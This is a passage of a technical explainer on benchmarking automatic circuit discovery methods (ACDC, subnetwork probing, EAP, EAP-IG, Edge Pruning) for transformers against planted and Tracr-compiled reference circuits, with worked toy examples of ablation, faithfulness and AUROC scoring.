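# Testing circuit discovery methods on transformers with planted circuits

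## Why test circuit discovery on a model whose circuit is already known?

Circuit discovery is the search for a small part of a neural network that produces a particular behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms a person can follow. Researchers first searched for circuits by hand, and since 2023 they have proposed a series of automatic methods.

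An automatic circuit discovery method always returns a circuit, but for an ordinary trained network nobody knows the true circuit to compare it with. Researchers have therefore built small networks with circuits they planted themselves. On these networks, the methods return circuits that differ from one another and are partly wrong. To understand these results, readers need to know how a network is represented as a graph and how researchers score part of that graph.

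### The network as a graph

These networks are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A stack of layers revises these vectors, and the model uses the final vectors to compute a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. Each layer usually has attention heads, which move information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, a small, simple network that transforms the vector at each position separately. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model used in many circuit studies, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP layer, for a total of 144 heads.

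Each component in a transformer adds its output to the residual stream, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) define in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* as the sum of the original token vectors and everything that earlier layers have added. Every later component, not just the next one, takes its input from this sum through a linear map. Because both steps are linear, the input to a head in layer 10 splits (leaving aside a rescaling step) into a piece from the first MLP layer, a piece from each head in layer 3, and so on. Multiplying the output weights of one layer by the input weights of another gives the strength of the direct link between them, however many layers lie in between.

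The natural graph of a transformer has the components as its nodes and an edge from every component to every later one. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so they have no edges between them. The number of edges grows fast with the number of components. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, count 32,923 edges in GPT-2 small, treating the three inputs of each head separately. A circuit is a subgraph made up of some of these nodes and edges, which together supposedly carry out one task.

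### Ablation and faithfulness

Researchers test whether an edge matters by replacing the signal it carries and watching the output. The standard example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The measure of success was the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. It averaged 3.56, and the model gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

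That sentence is a clean input. A corrupted input keeps the same form but removes the information the task depends on. For IOI, it is the same template with three unrelated names, so no name is the obvious answer. Ablation means replacing an internal signal, and it has three common versions. Zero ablation replaces the signal with zeros, mean ablation with its average over many inputs, and resample ablation with its value on another input, usually a corrupted one.

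The choice of zero, mean or resample ablation can change whether an edge counts as important. For example, suppose a toy model consists of the input, head A, an MLP layer M, head B and the output, in that order, with ten edges joining each node to every later one. The logit difference is the sum of what arrives at the output. On the clean sentence, B contributes 6 and M contributes 2, so the model scores 8; the input and A contribute nothing directly on any sentence. B contributes −1 on the corrupted sentence and 1 on average, while M always contributes 2. Ablating the edge B → output lowers the score from 8 to 2 (zero), 3 (mean) or 1 (resample), so the edge counts as important under all three. Ablating M → output lowers the score to 6 under zero ablation but leaves it at 8 under mean or resample ablation, because the replacement value is also 2.

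Faithfulness extends this test to a whole circuit. It measures how closely the model's output matches the original when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Suppose the proposed circuit for the toy model is input → A, input → B, A → B and B → output, and B doesn't use M. Ablating the other six edges with zeros gives a score of 6 out of 8, or 75%, while mean or resample ablation gives 8 out of 8. Zero ablation also removes a signal's average value, which later components may rely on as a fixed offset. Wang and colleagues found it noisy and used mean ablation instead. Their IOI circuit reached 87% of the full model's logit difference. Conmy and colleagues preferred resample ablation, and used KL divergence to measure how far the circuit's whole probability distribution over next tokens was from the model's.

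Researchers can also ablate a node instead of an edge. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) explain in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that replacing a node's output changes what all later components receive, whereas replacing the signal on an edge changes what only one of them receives. Node ablation is therefore less precise, but it takes less compute.

### Scoring a discovered circuit against a reference

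When the reference circuit is known, we can score a method by counting edges. The true positive rate is the share of the circuit's edges that the method kept. The false positive rate is the share of edges outside the circuit that it kept. Most methods either score each edge or have a setting that controls how strict they are, so we can learn little about a method from a single run. Conmy and colleagues varied the strictness and plotted the true positive rate against the false positive rate. The area under that curve is called the AUROC.

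If we take the four edges proposed above as the toy model's reference circuit, six edges lie outside it. A method ranks all ten edges, and the table shows the two rates as the method keeps more of them.

| Edge added, best score first | In the reference? | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| B → output | yes | 1/4 | 0/6 |
| A → B | yes | 2/4 | 0/6 |
| M → output | no | 2/4 | 1/6 |
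| input → A | yes | 3/4 | 1/6 |
| input → M | no | 3/4 | 2/6 |
| input → B | yes | 4/4 | 2/6 |
| the other four | no | 4/4 | 6/6 |

AUROC is the probability that a random edge from the reference circuit outranks a random edge from outside it. There are 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs. B → output and A → B each outrank all six outside edges, input → A outranks five, and input → B outranks four. The reference edge therefore ranks higher in 21 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.875. Random guessing would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

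On a large graph, a method can have a high AUROC and still return a circuit in which most edges are wrong. The IOI reference circuit that Conmy and colleagues used has 1,041 edges, and almost 32,000 other edges in the graph are outside it. A method that recovered all 1,041 at a false positive rate of 5% would have an AUROC of at least 0.95, but the circuit it returned at that setting would also include about 1,600 wrong edges, more than the number of correct ones.

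### Why circuits found by people make weak references

This counting assumes the reference is correct. For language models, the reference has usually been a circuit people worked out by hand, and Conmy and colleagues warned in their own paper that these circuits probably included extra edges and missed more important ones.

The way Conmy and colleagues built the IOI reference makes the extra edges plausible. Wang and colleagues had described 26 heads in seven groups. Some heads detect that a name occurs twice, some steer attention away from the repeated name, and some copy the remaining name to the output. To turn this into a list of edges, Conmy and colleagues connected every head in one group to every head in any group it was supposed to feed, and added all the connections between these heads and the MLP layers. This gave 1,041 edges, which nobody had checked individually.

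The circuit also seems incomplete. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, which should affect both equally if the circuit contains everything the model uses. Removing randomly chosen heads did affect both about equally, but a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal left the two logit differences 3.09 apart, which is 87% of the full model's logit difference. Part of the problem is redundancy. When the researchers knocked out all three of the main name-copying heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit, using an effect of 2% as the cut-off. They called that choice arbitrary, and a different cut-off would have produced a different circuit to treat as ground truth.

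The reference circuit for another common task, Docstring, is even less reliable. The task is to predict the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function, and the model is a small four-layer transformer. The people who found the circuit proposed its edges but had no software to test them. When Conmy and colleagues tested them, the circuit's mean logit difference was −1.6, against 0.48 for the full model, so on average the circuit favoured a wrong name. Size explains some of this, since an automatically found circuit with 34 edges, against the reference's 37, did no better. But size can't explain all of it. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of exactly the reference's size on held-out Docstring prompts, and several automatic methods produced circuits that scored higher than the reference's 34%. A benchmark that lowers a method's score for departing from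 this reference may be penalising an improvement.

To examine the IOI circuit more directly, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, ran GPT-2 small on 10,000 IOI prompts and resample-ablated one node at a time. They defined a node's effect as the share of prompts on which the model's answer came out wrong. This effect averaged 0.028 for nodes in the published circuit and 0.009 for nodes outside it, so the circuit's nodes do matter more on average. But the two groups overlap. A quarter of the circuit's nodes had an effect of 0.008 or less, and 0.008 was also the median for nodes outside the circuit.

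These numbers are small, and some of the overlap may be noise. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small prefers the wrong name in 0.7% of cases with nothing ablated, so an effect of 0.008 is probably close to no effect. A tiny effect also doesn't prove that a head does nothing, because backup heads can compensate for its loss. But the measurement does show that single-node effects can't confirm where the published boundary lies.

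The first MLP layer had an effect of 0.999, meaning that ablating this one node spoiled nearly every answer. Wang and colleagues had restricted their study to attention heads, the only components that move information between positions, and left the MLP layers for later work. They knew that the first one mattered, because knocking it out reversed the sign of the logit difference in their appendix. Gupta and colleagues excluded the layer from both groups in their comparison, and wrote that the reference used by Conmy and colleagues doesn't count it as part of the circuit either. But Conmy and colleagues describe a reference that includes the MLP connections. The two papers therefore disagree about what the field's most used reference contains, even though they share an author.

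A reference circuit also depends on the ablation used to find it. Miller and colleagues re-scored the IOI circuit with different combinations of node or edge ablation, mean or resample values, and all or only some token positions. The original study had reported 87% faithfulness, but some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below zero. They argue that the original researchers might have chosen different edges if they had used one of these combinations. They conclude that a circuit's overlap with a "ground truth" can mislead when the two were found with different ablations.

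Some papers still treat the IOI circuit as a reference. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) describes it as the nearest thing to ground truth in a realistic language model, because people found it by hand and worked out what each group of heads does. *S³martCirc* (2026) scores a new method by the share of the circuit's nodes it recovers and calls the circuit a "reliable reference". The IOI circuit may well be the nearest thing to ground truth, as no other circuit in a language model has had as much scrutiny, but it can still be too rough to rank methods by. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that different combinations of method and metric each find a different subset of the IOI heads, and that none finds them all. We can't tell from the IOI circuit how much of this is due to methods missing heads and how much is due to people having listed heads that the model barely uses.

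A planted circuit removes most of this doubt. The model's makers either compile the circuit from a program, with a tool called Tracr, or train a transformer to follow a graph they have chosen, as Gupta and colleagues did for InterpBench, their collection of 86 small models. When a method misses part of a planted circuit, the fault can still lie with the method, the scoring or the reference. The method may estimate the effect of an ablation badly, or discard an edge early that matters later. The scoring may apply a different standard from the one used in the search. In the toy model, a reference based on zero ablation would contain M → output. Resample ablation would correctly show that this edge changes nothing, and a method that uses it would be penalized for omitting the edge. The reference may also misdescribe the model if training left a second route to the answer that the makers failed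 to remove.

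## How do the competing methods search for a circuit?

A circuit is a subset of a model's edges, so even the toy model, with ten edges, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible circuits, and GPT-2 small has far too many to try them all. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) defines the ideal search result as the circuit whose output stays closest to the full model's, averaged over the task's examples, among all circuits that leave out at least a chosen share of the edges.

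No practical method solves this problem exactly. ACDC ablates edges one after another and never revisits a decision. Subnetwork probing and Edge Pruning replace the choice to keep or remove each part with a number between 0 and 1, which gradient descent can adjust. HISP, EAP and EAP-IG estimate the importance of every part from a few runs of the model and keep the parts with the highest scores.

In circuit discovery, all of these methods have started from pairs of clean and corrupted inputs and a metric, such as the logit difference or the KL divergence from the full model. The compute they need depends mainly on how many forward and backward passes they make. A forward pass runs the model on an input. A backward pass then works back from the metric to compute its gradient, which is how fast the metric would change with a small change in each internal signal.

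The toy model can show how the methods differ once B has a definite rule. Suppose head A sends B a signal of 3 on the clean sentence and 0 on the corrupted one. B multiplies this signal by 3, caps the result at 6, and then subtracts the value it reads directly from the input, which is 0 on the clean sentence and 1 on the corrupted one. B still contributes 6 on the clean sentence and −1 on the corrupted one, and with M's constant 2 the full model still scores 8.

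### ACDC

Conmy and colleagues designed ACDC to imitate what researchers had been doing by hand. It begins with the whole graph as its circuit, runs the model once on the corrupted inputs and stores every signal. Then it visits the nodes from the output back to the input and tries each node's incoming edges in turn:

1. Replace the edge's signal with the stored corrupted one, leaving all earlier removals in place.
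2. Run the model on the clean inputs and measure the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and the circuit's.
3. If the divergence has risen by less than a threshold τ, remove the edge for good. Otherwise, restore it.

With G for the full model, H for the current circuit and H∖e for the same circuit without edge e, the condition for removal is

KL(G‖H∖e) − KL(G‖H) < τ

The toy example uses the distance between the circuit's score and the full model's score of 8 in place of the KL divergence, with τ = 0.5. Corrupting B → output lowers the score to 1, so ACDC keeps that edge. It removes the other three edges into the output because they make no difference. At B, it removes M → B but keeps A → B (the score without it is 2) and input → B (the score without it is 7). M now feeds nothing, so ACDC also removes its two incoming edges. At A, it keeps input → A. After ten trials, only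 the four edges of the reference circuit remain. With τ = 2, ACDC would also have removed input → B.

The threshold τ controls the circuit's size and applies to each step separately. ACDC compares each trial with the current circuit rather than with the full model, so a thousand removals that each raise the divergence by slightly less than τ could together raise it by almost 1,000τ. Conmy and colleagues tried incoming edges from later layers first, and within a layer they went from higher-numbered heads to lower-numbered ones. The order of the trials affected the result in one of their experiments.

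"Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability" recommends KL divergence because it is never negative and applies to any task where a model predicts the next token. Logit difference is harder to use, since a circuit can score higher than the full model if it lacks a component that suppresses the right answer. In one run of an early version of ACDC that maximised logit difference on IOI, the circuit's score ranged from 1.5 to 5.0.

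ACDC's main drawback is that it is slow, because it needs one trial for each edge and each trial runs the model on every example. When Bhaskar and colleagues ran it on GPT-2 small with a single H100, a high-end graphics processor, it took just over five hours with 200 IOI examples and more than eleven hours with 400.

### Subnetwork probing

Learned masks remove the need to test each edge separately. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, introduced subnetwork probing to test whether the language model BERT had learned linguistic properties such as parts of speech, rather than to find circuits. They looked for a part of the network that could label these properties by multiplying the model's weights by masks, which are numbers between 0 (the weight is deleted) and 1 (the weight is unchanged).

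Gradient descent can only adjust quantities that vary smoothly, so it can't flip a mask from 1 to 0 directly. Cao and colleagues instead drew each mask Z at random, from a distribution with a parameter θ that gradient descent can shift:

S = σ((log(U / (1 − U)) + θ) / β)

Z = min(1, max(0, 1.2 × S − 0.1))

Here U is a random number between 0 and 1, σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a fixed temperature that controls how strongly the values of S cluster near 0 and 1. The second line stretches S to the range from −0.1 to 1.1, then sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, so Z has a nonzero probability of being exactly 0 or exactly 1. A higher θ makes Z = 1 more likely.

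Training then minimises

task loss + λ × (average probability that a mask is above zero)

For a single mask, that probability is σ(θ + β log 11), a smooth function of θ. The first term favours keeping whatever helps with the task, the second favours deleting everything, and the penalty strength λ sets the balance between them. Cao and colleagues held λ at zero for the first quarter of training, raised it steadily over the next half and then left it fixed.

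Conmy and colleagues made three changes to turn this into a circuit discovery method. They dropped the small classifier that Cao and colleagues had trained on top of the model. They replaced the task loss with the metric that ACDC uses, usually KL divergence. And they moved the masks from the weights to the outputs of components, so that a component passes on

Z × (its current output) + (1 − Z) × (its output on the corrupted input)

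A mask of 0 now means resample ablation instead of deletion, and a mask of 0.5 means an even blend of the original and resampled signals. After training, they rounded every mask to 0 or 1, because a partly ablated component isn't clearly in or out of the circuit. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) still uses the original version, with masks on weights, as Cao and colleagues did, and rounds them at a threshold.

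Conmy and colleagues tested a version with one mask per node. To compare the result with an edge-level reference, they counted every edge between two surviving nodes as part of the circuit. In the toy model, the best outcome keeps the input, A and B and masks M. This gives six edges, the four in the reference plus A → output and input → output. Gupta and colleagues also used a version with one mask per edge, which can leave out those two extra edges but needs ten masks in the toy model instead of four.

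Each training step takes one forward and one backward pass on a batch of examples, however many masks there are. But training takes many steps (Gupta and colleagues trained for 3,000 epochs), and each value of λ requires a new run. The right value isn't obvious beforehand. For one task, Conmy and colleagues tried 32 values between 0.01 and 250.

### HISP and EAP

Gradients can also give an estimate of importance without any training. Head importance scoring for pruning (HISP) goes back to work by Michel, Levy and Neubig in 2019 on which attention heads a model can do without. Conmy and colleagues included a modified version in the first tests of ACDC. It gives a component C the score

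I(C) = average over examples of |(C(x) − C(x′)) · ∂F/∂C(x)|

where C(x) is the component's output on the clean input, C(x′) is its output on the corrupted input, F is the metric and the dot stands for the product of two vectors. A component scores highly if its output differs a lot between the two inputs and the metric is sensitive to that difference. Conmy and colleagues scored the query, key and value signals of each head (the three inputs that they had also treated separately in the graph) and the output of each MLP layer. They rescaled the scores within layers and kept the top k. As with node masks, the circuit then includes every edge between the survivors.

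Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the same estimate to edges and called the method edge attribution patching. For an edge from node u to node v, the score is

score(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∂L/∂(input of v)

where zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the clean and corrupted outputs of u, L is the metric, and the gradient comes from the clean run. This is a first-order Taylor approximation. The gradient describes how the metric responds to a tiny change in the signal, and EAP assumes that the response stays proportional all the way to the corrupted value.

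EAP is fast because the input to a node v is the sum of the signals that reach it through the residual stream. A small change to any one signal has the same effect as an equal change to the sum, so one gradient per receiving node is enough for all its incoming edges. A single backward pass computes the gradients for every node, and scoring the entire graph requires only this pass, one clean forward pass and one corrupted forward pass. In timings by Bhaskar and colleagues, EAP took 21 seconds with 200 examples, while ACDC took five hours with the same examples.

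ACDC tries each edge once, so its number of forward passes grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes, not exponentially as Syed and colleagues describe. EAP still needs far fewer passes, because the number it makes per pair of inputs doesn't depend on the size of the graph.

Syed and colleagues average the scores over pairs of inputs, rank the edges by absolute score and keep the top k as the circuit. One scoring run yields circuits of every size, whereas ACDC and subnetwork probing need a new run for each setting. Because the ranking uses absolute scores, the circuit can also include edges that lower the metric. Whether those edges belong there depends on the goal. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) separate two goals that earlier work often mixed up: finding the components that improve performance on a task, and finding every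 component that strongly affects it in either direction. They measure each goal with its own score.

EAP can't use the KL divergence from the full model as its metric. Nothing is ablated on the clean run, so the divergence is zero, its minimum. The gradient there is also zero, so every edge would get a score of zero. Syed and colleagues instead used task-specific metrics such as the logit difference.

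The same problem can affect a single edge under any metric. In the toy model, the score for B → output is (−1 − 6) × 1 = −7, exactly the effect ACDC measured, because the output adds up its inputs. For A → B, the signal of 3 is multiplied to 9, well above the cap of 6, so a small change in the signal has no effect on B. The gradient and the edge's score are therefore both zero, even though fully ablating the edge lowers the model's score by 6.

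### EAP-IG

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, proposed EAP-IG to deal with such flat spots. They borrowed integrated gradients, a technique that researchers had already used to find out which parts of an input matter to a network's answer. It takes the gradient at several points between the corrupted and the clean input and averages the results. No sentence lies halfway between two sentences, so the method blends the vectors that represent their tokens at the start of the model. If z is the list of vectors for the clean input and z′ the list for the corrupted one, the score is

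score(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) × Σ ∂L(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′))/∂(input of v), for k = 1, …, m

With m = 1, the only point is the clean input and the method reduces to EAP. Hanna and colleagues used m = 5. In the toy model, if A responds proportionally to its input, the five points give signals of 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. B's output has a slope of 3 at the first three points, which lie below the cap, and 0 at the last two. The average slope is 1.8, so the score for A → B is −3 × 1.8 = −5.4, close to the true effect of −6.

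EAP-IG takes about m times as much compute as EAP. Integrated gradients usually needs 20 to 300 steps, but Hanna and colleagues tested values of m up to 50 on three tasks and found that circuits were similarly faithful for all m above 2. They suggest that fewer steps are enough because a clean and a corrupted sentence may be closer together than an image and the black image often used as its baseline. The blended inputs also make KL divergence usable, because the model's output on a blend differs from its output on the clean input.

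They also changed the selection step. Taking the top k edges often leaves a node with no edge into it or no edge out of it, so it can't carry information from the input to the output. Their greedy search starts with only the output node. At each step, it adds the edge with the highest absolute score among those that lead into a node already in the circuit, along with that edge's source node. Every node therefore has a path to the output. Finally, they remove any node that has no incoming edges.

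In 2024, Marks and colleagues published a second method, with nearly the same name, that interpolates activations instead of inputs. It keeps the clean sentence as the input and sets the output of the source node u to a series of blends between its corrupted and clean values. Only u and the nodes that depend on it change, whereas blending the inputs changes every activation in the model at once. This method needs more passes because changing an early node alters everything after it, so only nodes that run in parallel can share a pass. GPT-2 small has 12 attention layers and 12 MLP layers in sequence, so it needs at least 24 rounds of m passes instead of one round.

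Hanna and colleagues compared the two on six tasks and found them about equally faithful. They also found another variant in the code that Miller and colleagues released with their study of faithfulness metrics. This variant blends the outputs of all nodes at once. Even a much simpler method, which averages the gradients on just the clean and corrupted inputs, was worse than EAP-IG on only one of the six tasks.

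These variants make it harder to compare results across papers. Gupta and colleagues ran "EAP with integrated gradients" on InterpBench with ten steps, but they credit the method to Marks and colleagues, so they may have used the version that interpolates activations.

### Edge Pruning

Edge Pruning, by Bhaskar and colleagues, returns to learned masks and makes them work on larger models and datasets. Like edge subnetwork probing, it has one mask per edge and draws the masks from the distribution that Cao and colleagues used. The input of node i becomes

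Σ [zⱼᵢ × yⱼ + (1 − zⱼᵢ) × ỹⱼ], summed over all earlier nodes j

where yⱼ is the current output of node j, ỹⱼ is its output on the corrupted input and zⱼᵢ is the mask on the edge between them. The method minimises the KL divergence from the full model, plus a term for the size of the circuit.

This size term is the main difference from subnetwork probing. Instead of fixing a penalty and seeing what size results, the researcher chooses a target sparsity t, the share of edges to remove. If s is the current sparsity, the extra term is

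λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)²

Gradient descent adjusts the masks to reduce the total, while gradient ascent adjusts λ₁ and λ₂ to increase it, so the penalty keeps growing as long as the circuit is too big. On GPT-2 small, Bhaskar and colleagues raised t from zero over the first 2,500 of 3,000 steps. The final sparsity was usually slightly below t, so they sometimes set t above 1, even though no circuit can reach that target.

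Training with edge masks alone had trouble reaching high sparsity, so the method also used a mask for each node, multiplied with the masks on that node's outgoing edges. Setting a node's mask to zero removed all of those edges. At the end, the method rounded the masks at a threshold chosen to keep the share of edges implied by the average mask value. This threshold usually fell between 0.2 and 0.8.

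Edge masks take a lot of memory. In an ordinary transformer, all components read from one running sum, but with edge masks each node receives its own mixture of clean and corrupted signals. The model therefore has to keep all earlier outputs and add them up again for every node. The running time depends on the number of training steps and hardly at all on the number of examples. Edge Pruning took 2,756 seconds with 200 examples and 3,042 seconds with 100,000. EAP has to process every example, and its time rose from 21 seconds to 12,260 over the same increase. The largest model Bhaskar and colleagues tried was CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.88 million edges. Each run took about 35 hours on 32 processors.

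### The present range

Researchers have since developed more gradient-based estimates. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitKIT, a software library that provides one interface for thirteen discovery algorithms. Ten of them are EAP or variants of it. One of these, EAP-GP, replaces the straight line between the clean and corrupted inputs with a path computed one step at a time. The path starts at the clean input, and each step moves in the direction that brings the model's output closer to its output on the corrupted input. EAP-GP takes about twice as much computation as EAP-IG with the same number of steps.

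The remaining three are ACDC, IBCircuit and CD-T. IBCircuit learns masks by gradient descent. Its objective has one term that preserves task performance and another that limits how much information the masked model lets through. CD-T splits every activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part, carries both through the model without using gradients, and scores each component by how much relevant signal it contributes. Neither IBCircuit nor CD-T needs corrupted inputs, which helps when a task has no natural counterpart to the clean sentence. IBCircuit is the library's only method with learned masks, since the library doesn't include subnetwork probing or Edge Pruning.

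Seth and colleagues tested six of the thirteen algorithms on four families of language models. They validated the other seven only on GPT-2 with the IOI task, where the reference circuit is uncertain.

A method's name doesn't always identify the procedure that was run. Seth and colleagues' formula for EAP-IG blends the activations at the receiving node, which matches neither Hanna and colleagues' version nor Marks and colleagues'. The library lists a separate algorithm for activations, so its default probably blends the inputs, and the formula is probably a loose summary. Seth and colleagues also describe ACDC differently from the original. In their description, the metric must stay within a tolerance of the full model's value, which would stop small losses from adding up.

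The metric can vary along with the method. On InterpBench's classification tasks, Gupta and colleagues ran ACDC and both versions of subnetwork probing with KL divergence, but ran EAP and EAP-IG with cross-entropy, which rises as the model gives less probability to the right answer. On tasks with numerical answers, they used squared distance for ACDC and subnetwork probing, and mean absolute error for EAP and EAP-IG. A difference in AUROC between ACDC and EAP could therefore come partly from the metric.

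The table shows what each method measures. A method that judges edges "singly" scores each one with the rest of the model intact, which matters when two components can stand in for each other, like the backup heads in IOI.

| Method | Real ablation or estimate | Edges judged singly or jointly | Where it takes gradients | What it optimises or ranks by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Real | One at a time, with earlier removals in place | Nowhere | Removes an edge if KL divergence rises by less than τ |
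| Node subnetwork probing | Real, but partial until rounding | All nodes jointly | At the current mix of clean and corrupted signals | KL divergence plus λ times the expected share of nodes kept |
| Edge subnetwork probing | Real, but partial until rounding | All edges jointly | At the current mix | KL divergence plus λ times the expected share of edges kept |
| HISP | Estimate | Nodes singly | At the clean input | Ranks nodes by estimated change in the metric |
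| EAP | Estimate | Singly | At the clean input | Ranks edges by estimated change in the metric |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | Estimate | Singly | At m blends of the corrupted and clean inputs | Ranks edges by estimated change in the metric |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | Estimate | Singly | At the clean input, with the source node's output at m blended values | Ranks edges by estimated change in the metric |
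| Edge Pruning | Real, but partial until rounding | All edges jointly | At the current mix | KL divergence, with a penalty for missing the target sparsity t |

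## Why did methods fail on compiled programs and then recover them perfectly?

The most direct way to plant a circuit is to write an algorithm as a program and translate it into a transformer's weights, without training. Conmy and colleagues used two such models in their 2023 tests. When they ablated edges by replacing their signals with ones from corrupted inputs, ACDC, HISP and node subnetwork probing all fell well short of recovering either circuit. When they used zeros instead, with the same models and reference circuits, ACDC recovered both without error. One of the two programs is short enough to trace signal by signal, so we can find where the low scores came from.

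### How Tracr turns a program into weights

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, introduced a compiler that takes programs written in RASP and outputs the weights of a working transformer. RASP is a small language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed in 2021 to describe the computations a transformer can perform. Its variables are sequences with one value per token position. Two of them come with the language: `tokens`, which is the input itself, and `indices`, which numbers the positions from 0. Programs build new sequences from these with three kinds of operation:

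- An elementwise operation computes a new value at each position from the values already there. Multiplying `indices` by 3 turns 0, 1, 2 into 0, 3, 6.
- Select compares positions with each other and produces a grid of ones and zeros, which records where each position will take its information from.
- Aggregate gives each position the average of a sequence's values over the positions it selected.

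Suppose a sequence has three positions. The first selects only itself, the second selects nothing, and the third selects the first two. Aggregating the values 10, 20 and 30 then gives 10, 0 and 15.

Tracr first turns the program into a graph of operations. It lists every value each variable could take, which is possible because the vocabulary and input length are limited. Then it translates each operation separately. Elementwise operations become MLP layers, which work as lookup tables for categories and as piecewise linear approximations for numbers. A select and its aggregate become one attention head. Finally, Tracr assigns these parts to layers in dependency order and writes out the weight matrices.

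The parts exchange variables through the residual stream, where Tracr gives each variable its own directions, at right angles to those of every other variable. A categorical variable, such as a token or a position, gets one direction for each possible value, with a 1 in the direction of its current value and a 0 in the others. A numerical variable gets a single direction, and its value is the distance along that direction. Tracr reserves these directions through the whole network, even in layers that don't use the variable.

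Attention heads can't select with exact ones and zeros, because a softmax function turns their scores into positive weights that sum to 1. Tracr gets close by multiplying the scores by 100, so that the selected positions share almost all of the weight equally. It also puts a special token at the start of every input, which a position can attend to when it selects nothing else.

### One program, traced on four tokens

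The main example in the Tracr paper computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". Conmy and colleagues used the same program and called it xproportion. It has three lines:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks the "x" tokens with a 1. The second makes every position select itself and all earlier positions, and the third averages the marks over them. On the input x, a, c, x, this gives:

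| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | x | a | c | x |
| `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Positions selected | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| `frac_prevs` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The compiled model has two layers, each with one head and one MLP layer, and a residual stream of 14 dimensions. Twelve of these hold the input (the tokens, the positions and a constant 1), and the other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. The first MLP layer computes `is_x`, and the second layer's head computes `frac_prevs`. The first layer's head and the second MLP layer do nothing and are there only because a transformer alternates between attention and MLP layers.

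This computation uses four edges. The first MLP layer needs the tokens from the input. The second-layer head needs the `is_x` values from that MLP layer and the positions directly from the input to determine which tokens come earlier. The output needs the head's result.

### The 2023 test

Besides xproportion, Conmy and colleagues tested a three-layer model that reverses a list, so that 0, 3, 2, 1 becomes 1, 2, 3, 0. Their reference circuits had 10 and 15 edges, more than the four above because their graph divides each head into several nodes. To get corrupted inputs, they shuffled the dataset so that each input took its replacement signals from a different one. These models don't output next-token probabilities, so the metric was the L2 distance (the ordinary geometric distance) between the output and the right answer. The AUROCs for edges were:

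| Program | Ablation | ACDC | HISP | Node subnetwork probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xproportion | Resample | 0.679 | 0.679 | 0.525 |
| Reverse | Resample | 0.200 | 0.577 | 0.193 |
| xproportion | Zero | 1.000 | 0.679 | 0.829 |
| Reverse | Zero | 1.000 | 0.577 | 0.801 |

A score of 0.200 looks far worse than guessing partly because of how Conmy and colleagues drew their curves. Their pessimistic rule counts every tie between a reference edge and an outside edge as a loss, while the usual rule gives half credit. If ACDC had returned the same three of the reversal circuit's 15 edges at every threshold, and no wrong ones, its AUROC would be 3/15 = 0.200 under the pessimistic rule and 0.600 under the usual one. The reported score is therefore compatible with a circuit that was incomplete but had no wrong edges.

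Conmy and colleagues report that, with zero ablation, ACDC recovered the circuits at any threshold above zero. This can't be literally true, since a high enough threshold would remove every edge, but it is plausible for even the smallest thresholds. In a compiled model, an edge outside the circuit carries nothing the receiving node uses. Zeroing it leaves the output unchanged, so any positive threshold removes it. ACDC also succeeded on a finer graph of individual neurons and residual stream dimensions, where it again kept only parts that the programs used.

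HISP's scores didn't change. They were also identical under both ablations on two of the three language tasks in the same tables, and nearly identical on the third. The two versions of its formula should rank a language model's components differently, so the ablation setting may not have taken effect in those runs. But HISP would probably have done poorly with zero ablation on xproportion anyway. Shrinking the position signals slightly lowers the attention scores of all selected positions by the same amount and leaves them far above the rest, so the head's attention hardly changes. The gradient is therefore close to zero, even though removing the signals completely would ruin the result.

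Readers could easily blame the methods for the low scores on compiled programs, which turned out to have another explanation. In *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, O'Neill and Bui (2024) cited the ACDC paper as showing that every kind of automatic method does poorly at recovering known circuits in some situations, and concluded that researchers can't know in advance whether a circuit is accurate.

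### The edge that carries only positions

Miller and colleagues traced the problem in xproportion to the edge from the input to the second-layer head. The head uses only positional information from this edge, and that information is the same for every input.

The signal on this edge at position i can be written as

zᵢ(x) = tᵢ(x) + pᵢ

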